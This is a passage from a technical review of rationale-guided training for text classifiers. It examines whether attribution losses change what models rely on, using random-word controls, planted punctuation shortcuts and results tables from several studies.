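| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

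When the loss was applied to attention, the DecompX score didn't change, even when the loss became very low. When it was applied to rollout, the scores for all the attribution methods not used in the loss rose, and DecompX went from 57.5 to 81.3. This is hard to explain unless what the classifier depends on really changed. Applying the loss to gradient times input had a weaker effect on the other methods' scores.

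The constraint had a cost, however. These are the macro-F1 scores on the SST test set and on four out-of-domain collections:

| Training | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Joint, attention | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 | 91.88 | 84.15 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 | 91.30 | 84.29 |
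| Constrained, attention | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

The two kinds of classifier that clearly relied more on the marked words did worse on every collection. The result for gradient times input on long film reviews is very unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so the researchers had to train extra classifiers to collect 15 that did.

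Perhaps relying on the right words hurts because a rationale contains the words that justify a label but omits others that a classifier needs, such as a "but" before the real verdict. What the classifier learned about marked words also carried over only partly to new texts. On the 50 Yelp reviews, the rollout constraint raised the DecompX score from 60.3 to 67.9, a third of the rise on SST.

### Why the out-of-domain gains need another explanation

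Joint training with attention had the highest average score on long film reviews, at 93.1 compared with 91.0 for ordinary training, but reliance on marked words, as measured by DecompX, did not increase. Joint training with rollout scored 1.7 points above ordinary training, though its agreement scores barely changed under any attribution method. Across individual runs, too, classifiers whose attributions agreed better with the rationales were not better on out-of-domain texts, whether the researchers measured agreement on SST or on the new texts.

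The gains are modest. Of the four gains from attention guidance, only the 0.7 points on Yelp is more than two standard errors from zero. Ferreira and colleagues point out that much of the average improvement comes from having fewer bad runs, and on long film reviews the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. The loss might therefore stabilise training in general.

Joshi and colleagues gained 5.7 points on long film reviews over three runs by guiding the classifier with gradient times input. In nearly the same setup, Ferreira and colleagues gained 0.1 points over 15 runs. The first figure is accuracy and the second is macro-F1, but the two should be close here because half of the reviews are positive. The larger gain was probably due in large part to an unlucky run of the ordinary classifier.

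This is good evidence against the claim that joint training transfers better because it makes classifiers rely on plausible words. It is weaker evidence that such reliance is harmful, because the constrained classifiers are extreme cases. With rollout, their agreement score is 89.1, almost the same as the 89.4 of a network trained only on the attribution loss, which never learned to classify. A moderate increase in reliance might still help. The researchers varied lambda from 0 to 100, which must have produced intermediate cases, but they report only the two losses for those runs. They also tested only one model on one task, so the gain that Joshi and colleagues found in natural language inference remains unexplained.

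### Non-guided methods can mislead too

A non-guided score is easier to interpret when another test shows what the network depends on. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) had such a test for images, using a version of Ross and colleagues' handwritten digits. Each image has a grey square in one corner, and its shade indicates the digit only in training. Any network that depends on the square loses accuracy on the test images.

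Two of the extra losses they tested penalised attributions on the square, one using input gradients and the other Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions. Another rewarded Grad-CAM attributions on the digit. The first four rows show how much of the square's area each attribution method highlighted, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Measure | Ordinary | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Grad-CAM reward |
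|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 21.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 46.8 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy returned to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without squares, yet LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. With the reward, accuracy recovered almost fully, but the guided Grad-CAM score for the square got worse. Neither kind of score reliably showed whether the network still used the shortcut. When Friedrich and colleagues combined the input-gradient and Grad-CAM penalties, the square's score fell to about 3% or less under every attribution method except LIME, and accuracy was 98.1%.

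*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports the same kind of contradiction between guided and non-guided maps, and warns that a network may rely on another wrong reason after one is removed. In text, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that tests with deliberately misleading punctuation revealed a change in decisions that did not show up in SHAP attributions.

The model's decisions may have changed even when a non-guided score stays flat. DecompX is stronger evidence than LIME here because it did well in the removal test and its score changed when the constraint on rollout took effect. The image results also suggest that scores from related methods change together. Penalising input gradients eliminated the integrated-gradients score as well, but only halved the LIME score.

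### What LIME finds in the silver-rationale models

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya guided their intent classifiers by integrated gradients, a global method in the sense used here, and also scored four of the five models with LIME. LIME needs only the network's outputs for altered texts, so it doesn't use the gradients that enter the loss. Its token F1 against the silver rationales rose in all eight comparisons:

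| Dataset | Model | Token F1 with LIME | Gain with LIME | Gain with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | CNN | 0.196 → 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| ATIS | LSTM | 0.182 → 0.203 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| ATIS | BERT | 0.26 → 0.298 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| ATIS | RoBERTa | 0.253 → 0.302 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| SNIPS | CNN | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| SNIPS | LSTM | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| SNIPS | BERT | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.020 |
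| SNIPS | RoBERTa | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.013 |

In the attention-guided classifiers, the guided score rose sharply while most other scores barely changed. Here, the non-guided score improved more than the guided one in seven of eight cases. If these networks had only adjusted their gradients to satisfy the loss, the LIME score should have improved less than the guided one.

The gains are small, though. Rationales average 4.2 words, so BERT's gain on ATIS means one more marked word among the top five in about every six requests. The published SNIPS scores have only two decimals, so each gain could be off by 0.01, which equals the LSTM's entire gain.

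Each comparison also seems to rest on one ordinary run and one joint run. As a rough guide to chance variation, Ferreira and colleagues found that the share of marked tokens ranked near the top varied between ordinary runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.2 points, depending on the attribution method. Two ordinary runs could therefore easily differ by one to three points, so BERT's gain of 3.8 points is weak evidence by itself. Chance would be much less likely to produce gains in all eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of all eight changes going in the same direction would be about 0.8%. But if explanation scores influenced the choice of lambda, the search would have favoured the jointly trained models in every row.

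Better classifiers might also have more plausible attributions, whatever loss they are trained with. This could explain some of the plausibility gains on ATIS, where accuracy also rose. It doesn't explain the gains on SNIPS, where three of the four models improved by about 0.03 although accuracy stayed the same.

Another concern is that LIME and integrated gradients both compare the full request with depleted versions of it. LIME deletes words, while integrated gradients fades all the embeddings towards the baseline. Joint training might change how a network responds to depleted requests, and LIME's attributions could then change even if the network's responses to complete requests did not. DecompX would have been a more independent check for BERT and RoBERTa, and ATIS and SNIPS requests are short enough for it.

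Using silver rationales for evaluation is less of a problem for this question than for plausibility. The loss trained the networks to give more attribution to the words that the grammar rules mark, including those marked by mistake, so agreement with the same marks is the right test of whether the loss had an effect. The silver rationales are a problem only if higher agreement is interpreted as an improvement by human standards.

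Some of the published LIME figures are hard to believe. On SNIPS, the jointly trained LSTM has a sufficiency of −0.42 and a comprehensiveness of 0.57. Both can be correct only if the model's average confidence in its answers is between 0.57 and 0.58 on the full text and rises to almost exactly 1 when it is given only the top five words. A misprint seems much more likely, particularly as the same model's sufficiency with integrated gradients is 0.001.

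The LIME scores, like the integrated-gradients scores, are all below the score expected for five random words. Padding is a less likely cause here, because LIME normally scores only the words of the text. That makes it more likely that the rationales are shorter than reported, or that the networks rely on words outside them.

Agreement rose in every row and under two methods, so joint training probably made these networks depend slightly more on the marked words, at least when parts of the request are missing. If so, the code must differ from the published equation, whose average over classes would cancel the loss for probabilities. But the shift doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. On ATIS, LIME agreement rose most for RoBERTa, which classified about two more requests correctly, and less for the CNN, which classified about 35 more correctly.

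## Whether the content of the rationale matters

With joint training, the CNN classified about 35 more ATIS test requests correctly, and greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to explain this gain. The marks may therefore have contributed little, which can be tested by replacing them with wrong ones. For example, a program could mark "from" and "Boston" in the meal request instead of "meal" and "options", and make similar mistakes in every other training request. If the classifier improved because the rationales identified the words that matter, the gain should disappear or turn into a loss. If it improves just as much with the wrong marks, the attribution loss must help regardless of which words are marked.

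A complete test compares several versions of one model. One is trained in the ordinary way, without rationales. Another is trained with random words marked as the rationale, as many per text as the real rationale contains. Versions trained with automatic and human rationales show whether better rationales bring a larger gain. A last version uses a penalty that spreads attention evenly over the text, to test whether it is enough to stop the model from concentrating on a few words.

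In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, two methods called HINT and SCR train the model to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT's published accuracy on one test set was 46.7%, compared with 40.1% for the ordinary model. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports similar results with random regions, even when the program drew new ones in every pass through the training data.

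### Random words and human rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the comparison on text, training BERT and DeBERTa on long film reviews, SST sentences, HateXplain posts and VAST, a set of comments for or against a topic. They trained on 100, 200, 500 or all available texts. The loss compared top-layer attention with the marks in one of five ways: squared error, absolute error, KL divergence, the order loss, or the total attention on unmarked words. Each result is an average of three runs.

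The random words were a harsher control than words drawn from the whole sentence would have been, because the program avoided the human rationale wherever it could. An average SST sentence has 22 tokens, 10 of them in the rationale, so the program had to pick 10 of the other 12. BERT therefore learned to attend to nearly all the words outside the human rationale and not to the words that explained the label.

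The paper lists each loss separately. Averaged over the five losses, BERT's F1 scores were:

| Training texts | Ordinary | Even attention | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long reviews | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 200 long reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 500 long reviews | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1,472 long reviews | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 100 SST sentences | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
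| 200 SST sentences | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 SST sentences | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 6,541 SST sentences | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With 200 long reviews, human rationales raised F1 by 18 points and random words by 16. With 500, the gains were 15 and 13 points. The pattern was the same on texts from another source. BERT trained on 500 film reviews averaged an F1 on Yelp reviews of 0.53 with ordinary training, 0.74 with random words and 0.76 with human rationales. Spreading attention evenly had almost no effect in any of these cases.

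The large gains over ordinary training are partly an artefact, because ordinary training on 200 SST sentences failed. Its F1 of 0.37 is close to the 0.33 that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. The researchers searched for a learning rate separately for each method, and with 100 SST sentences they chose 0.0000001 for ordinary training. Five passes through 100 sentences in batches of 16 take 35 steps, which at this rate leave BERT almost unchanged. The comparison between random words and human rationales is more trustworthy because the paper lists only one learning rate and one lambda for each loss, apparently used with both kinds of marks.

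Human rationales had a clear advantage in one setting, when DeBERTa trained on 500 HateXplain posts. Its average F1 was 0.39 with ordinary training, 0.51 with random words and 0.65 with human rationales. Four of the five losses reached about 0.70 with human rationales and varied little between runs. With random words, the standard deviations were as high as 0.19, so some runs probably failed to learn the task. The advantage disappeared when the model trained on all 14,102 posts. Random words gave 0.72, human rationales 0.73 and attention 0.74, compared with 0.68 for ordinary training.

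Several of the other results can't settle the question. The published table for BERT on HateXplain is identical to the SST table. The VAST test set has only 21 comments, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost five points. For DeBERTa on texts from outside SST and VAST, nearly all the rows for random words match those for human rationales, probably because of a copying error. The evidence that random words often do as well as human rationales therefore comes mainly from BERT and film reviews.

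### Noise instead of information

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss adds noise to training, which makes it harder for a network to memorise accidental details. To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts, so that a network could lower its classification loss on the training set only by memorising. BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps of ordinary training and DeBERTa after about 70. With the attention loss, neither model overfitted during the test, and the curves were similar for random words and human rationales.

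This fits the results on small training sets, where overfitting is most likely. The test is not conclusive, because the paper doesn't give its learning rates, and a lower rate would also delay memorising.

A network can attend to the wrong words without performing worse, because a lower layer can, for example, copy information about "meal" into the position of "Boston".

Attributions from SHAP, which the loss didn't use, support this reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues scored agreement with the human rationales by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For BERT trained on all of SST with KL divergence, human rationales raised the agreement of attention from 0.49 to 0.83, but the agreement of SHAP fell from 0.64 to 0.61, the same score as with random words. Ferreira and colleagues had earlier found similar results with other attribution methods.

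DeBERTa on the full HateXplain set is an exception. Its SHAP agreement rose from 0.57 with ordinary training to 0.70 with random words and to an average of 0.72 with human rationales. If these figures are right, explanations can become more plausible even when the loss directs attention away from the rationale. The researchers observed more generally that accurate classifiers tended to have more plausible SHAP attributions. A random-word control is therefore useful when comparing explanation scores as well as accuracy.

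### A planted shortcut

The same researchers found better evidence for human rationales when they planted a misleading cue. They changed the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 long film reviews. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in negative ones. A network could then classify the altered reviews from punctuation alone.

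They tested each network on reviews with the cue, on unmodified reviews, and on reviews with the cue flipped, so that positive ones had question marks. A network that relies only on punctuation gets the first set right and the flipped set wrong. BERT scored at least 0.99 on reviews with the cue in every condition. Averaged over the five losses, its other F1 scores were:

| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | Ordinary | Random words | Human rationales |
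|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the punctuation cue, training with human rationales raised F1 on unmodified reviews by 22 points, compared with 5 points for random words. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of rationale directed attention away from the punctuation. The extra gain from human rationales must have come from directing attention towards words that express a verdict. Human rationales did better than random words with four of the five losses, by 5 to 35 points, while the order loss gave almost the same result with either.

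But the protection was limited. When half or more of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT still got almost every flipped review wrong. It had learned more about the words and could use them when the cue was missing, but it followed the punctuation when the two disagreed. A larger lambda improved the results on flipped reviews when people had made the marks. The researchers interpret this as lower reliance on the cue, although SHAP didn't reflect the change.

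The evidence from DeBERTa is weaker. With the cue in 75% of the training set, it already scored 0.88 on unmodified reviews without an attribution loss, and three of the losses raised this to 0.93 or 0.94 whether the marked words were human rationales or random. With absolute error as the loss and the lowest share of altered reviews, human rationales gave 0.73 on flipped reviews and random words 0.52, but the standard deviations over three runs were 0.24 and 0.34. The published standard deviations for unmodified reviews seem to repeat those for reviews with the cue, so it is hard to tell how stable the 17-point advantage of human rationales over random words is for BERT.

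### Human marks and tf-idf marks in stance detection

Jayaram and Allaway had compared human marks with automatic ones in 2021, though without random words. They trained BERT on VAST to decide whether a comment was for, against or neutral towards a topic. For 519 training comments, three crowdworkers each chose the words that mattered most, and the researchers gave more weight to workers who tended to agree with the others. They kept all 519 marked comments in every training set and reduced the number of unmarked ones:

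| Training comments | Share with marks | F1, ordinary | F1, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,438 | 3.9% | 0.692 | 0.684 |
| 3,801 | 13.7% | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 1,788 | 29.0% | 0.623 | 0.630 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the explanations looked much better. Researchers in language processing rated the attention weights for 40 comments that both versions had classified correctly after training on the medium-sized set. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for how well the highlighted words matched the stance rose from 0.18 to 1.12. The rating for whether a person could infer the stance from those words rose from 0.18 to 1.18, and the rating for irrelevant words fell from 1.71 to 1.06.

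The raters agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.14 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the first two differences are too large for this to matter much. However, those differences concern the attention weights, which the loss had trained directly. On the medium-sized training set, the distance between the human marks and gradient-times-input scores, which the loss didn't use, barely changed over the full test set (from 0.122 to 0.120). People preferred the new explanations, but the network's decisions may have stayed much the same.

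On the medium-sized set, Jayaram and Allaway also replaced the human marks with tf-idf values, and F1 fell from 0.673 to 0.655. They concluded that their method needs human annotations to work well. However, the network also scored 0.673 without any marks, so human marks didn't improve F1 and only avoided the loss seen with tf-idf. That loss is uncertain. With three runs each, the gap of 0.018 is a little over two standard errors if the tf-idf runs varied as much as the runs with human marks.

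The crowdworkers' choices also suggest a problem with the grammar rules used on intents. The rules delete every stopword from a rationale, and the attribution loss then pushes the attributions of these words towards zero. But on average, 44% of the words the crowdworkers marked were stopwords. In a sentence that began "I know of no one here who is even remotely excited", one worker chose "no one here". Negation probably matters more for stance than for intent, but the stopwords "how" and "what" can help identify an intent.

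### Which marks teach a model most

If content matters, some rationales should be better for training than others. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested with four transformers whether the best rationales are sufficient ones, meaning that a model can predict the label from the marked words alone. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient rationales tended to gain more from the attention loss, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on six datasets and had a p-value of 0.33. The other three models showed weak correlations or none.

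The analysis of individual texts seemed to suggest the opposite, because models were more often right about texts whose rationales were least sufficient. This is partly due to how sufficiency is calculated. The score is higher for less sufficient rationales, and it can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct class a probability above 0.5 for the full text, which means it classifies that text correctly. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to which rationales are worth training on.

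The same study compared two ways of combining several annotators' marks on HateXplain, keeping either every word that anyone had marked (the union) or only the words that all of them had marked (the intersection). The union gave larger relative gains for three of the four models, for example 22% against 14% for ModernBERT. The researchers took this as a sign that words that only some annotators marked are useful.

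The union's apparent advantage came from lower baselines. Ordinary training doesn't use the marks, so its F1 should have been about the same in both comparisons, but for ModernBERT it was 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison. Multiplying the baselines by the gains gives ModernBERT F1 scores after joint training of about 0.61 with the union and 0.62 with the intersection. For Pythia the scores were 0.62 and 0.64, and for BERT and GPT-Neo the union and intersection scores didn't differ.

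*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examines important words that automatic marking misses. In one example, a review begins "Painful to watch, but viewers willing to take a chance will be rewarded" and later praises riveting performances. Automatic marking with a list of strongly positive and negative words picks out "painful" and "riveting". Experts also marked "but" and "rewarded", and gave both much more weight than "painful".

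A strict attribution loss divides all the credit equally among the marked words and leaves none for an unmarked word like "but". Huang and colleagues proposed two remedies. The order loss only requires marked words to score above unmarked ones, so "but" can keep a substantial score. The gate loss skips a sentence at random, with a probability equal to the marked words' current share of the credit. If "riveting" and "painful" are both marked and "riveting" already has most of the credit, the loss rarely pushes up the score of "painful".

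They tested these losses on a CNN, with five runs each. One task was SST, with marks from a list of strongly positive and negative words. The other was to find the words in news text that indicate an event, where they marked every word that the training labels had identified as such an indicator at least once:

| Attribution loss | Accuracy on SST | F1 on event words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 0.698 |
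| Liu and Avci's | 84.8% | 0.703 |
| Strict | 85.1% | 0.705 |
| Gate | 85.2% | 0.714 |
| Order | 86.2% | 0.715 |
| Order and gate | 86.1% | 0.726 |

With the same rationales marked, changing the loss made more difference than first adding a strict one. Liu and Avci's loss, on which the loss used for intents is directly based, raised the SST score by 0.1 points.

This study also has the best evidence that wrong marks can do harm. When Huang and colleagues added random words to the marks for the event task, less than 10% noise made the strict loss perform worse than ordinary training. Removing about 30% of the marks instead nearly eliminated the strict loss's advantage. Performance with the gate loss fell only 0.6 points with 15% added noise.

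The contrast with BERT and random words probably has several causes. The CNN's loss used input gradients, which reflect the words more directly than top-layer attention does. The CNN also had 14,849 training sentences, so noise had less overfitting to prevent. Finally, the marks for the event task came from the labels, which made them unusually informative.

Content matters in training on written rationales too. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), the effects of different types of explanation varied with their relevance to the correct answer, even when their lengths were equalised. When Zhu and colleagues replaced rationales that had lowered performance with blank sequences of the same length, performance returned to the level of training on labels alone. The drop therefore came from the rationales' meaning rather than the extra text. But a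 model that learns to write a rationale has to learn its content, whereas a classifier can achieve a low attention loss without using the marked words.

### The accuracy gains on ATIS

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya compared joint training only with ordinary training. They didn't test random or human-marked words as rationales, so it isn't yet clear whether the grammar rules caused the accuracy gains. A penalty that merely reduced overfitting might also have raised the CNN's accuracy from 82% to 86%.

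The intent experiment lacks a control that trains the CNN on random words as rationales. This control would be easy to add, because a program can mark random words without a parser. It would mark as many words in each request as the grammar rules do and repeat the same search for lambda. If the CNN again reached about 86%, the parser would have added nothing to its accuracy. The result is hard to predict because random words helped BERT with a loss on attention but hurt a CNN with a loss on gradients, and the intent experiment trained a CNN with integrated gradients.

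Short requests call for a change in how the program draws the words. In an 11-word request with a four-word rationale, four random words from the other seven would often include "from", "to" and the names of cities, which are informative about flight requests. It would be better to draw $k$ of all $n$ words afresh in each pass. Each target $t_i$ is then 1 with probability $k/n$, and the average squared loss for a word is

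$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - t_i)^2\big] = \left(a_i - \frac{k}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The last term is constant. On average, the loss pulls every word towards the same attribution, while the changing targets add noise.

If random words worked as well as silver rationales, the reason could be that the content of a rationale doesn't matter, or that the silver rationales contain too many errors to be useful. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) raises the same question about images. There, the usual way of matching marks to image regions selected 5.4 objects per question when only 2.6 were relevant, so more than half of the supposedly informative marks were wrong. Human rationales for some of the ATIS training requests would distinguish between the two explanations.

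The gains in explanation scores are easier to attribute to the grammar rules. Agreement with the silver rationales rose on SNIPS even where accuracy stayed the same, and there is no obvious reason why random marks would have that effect. DeBERTa's SHAP scores on HateXplain are still a reason to test whether they would.

The results with planted punctuation support a more favourable view of rationales in general. Rationales may be most useful when a strong but misleading cue competes with the real reasons for a label, like "airlines" in the meal request or "airport" in the question about Charlotte. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* offers some support for this, using a task in which classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of the structure of an argument. The attention loss raised BERT's F1 by 14% on new topics and by 1% on familiar ones. But the loss lowered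 the other three models' scores on new topics, and the study had no random-word control.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of this benefit. In the punctuation experiment, BERT scored almost perfectly on reviews with the cue regardless of which rationales it had trained on, and human rationales helped only when the cue was absent or reversed. The ATIS test requests come from the same collection as the training requests, so "airlines" usually indicates the same class in both. Protection against misleading words would mainly improve accuracy on requests like the one about meal options on airlines, and BERT's 97% accuracy suggests that the test set has few of them.
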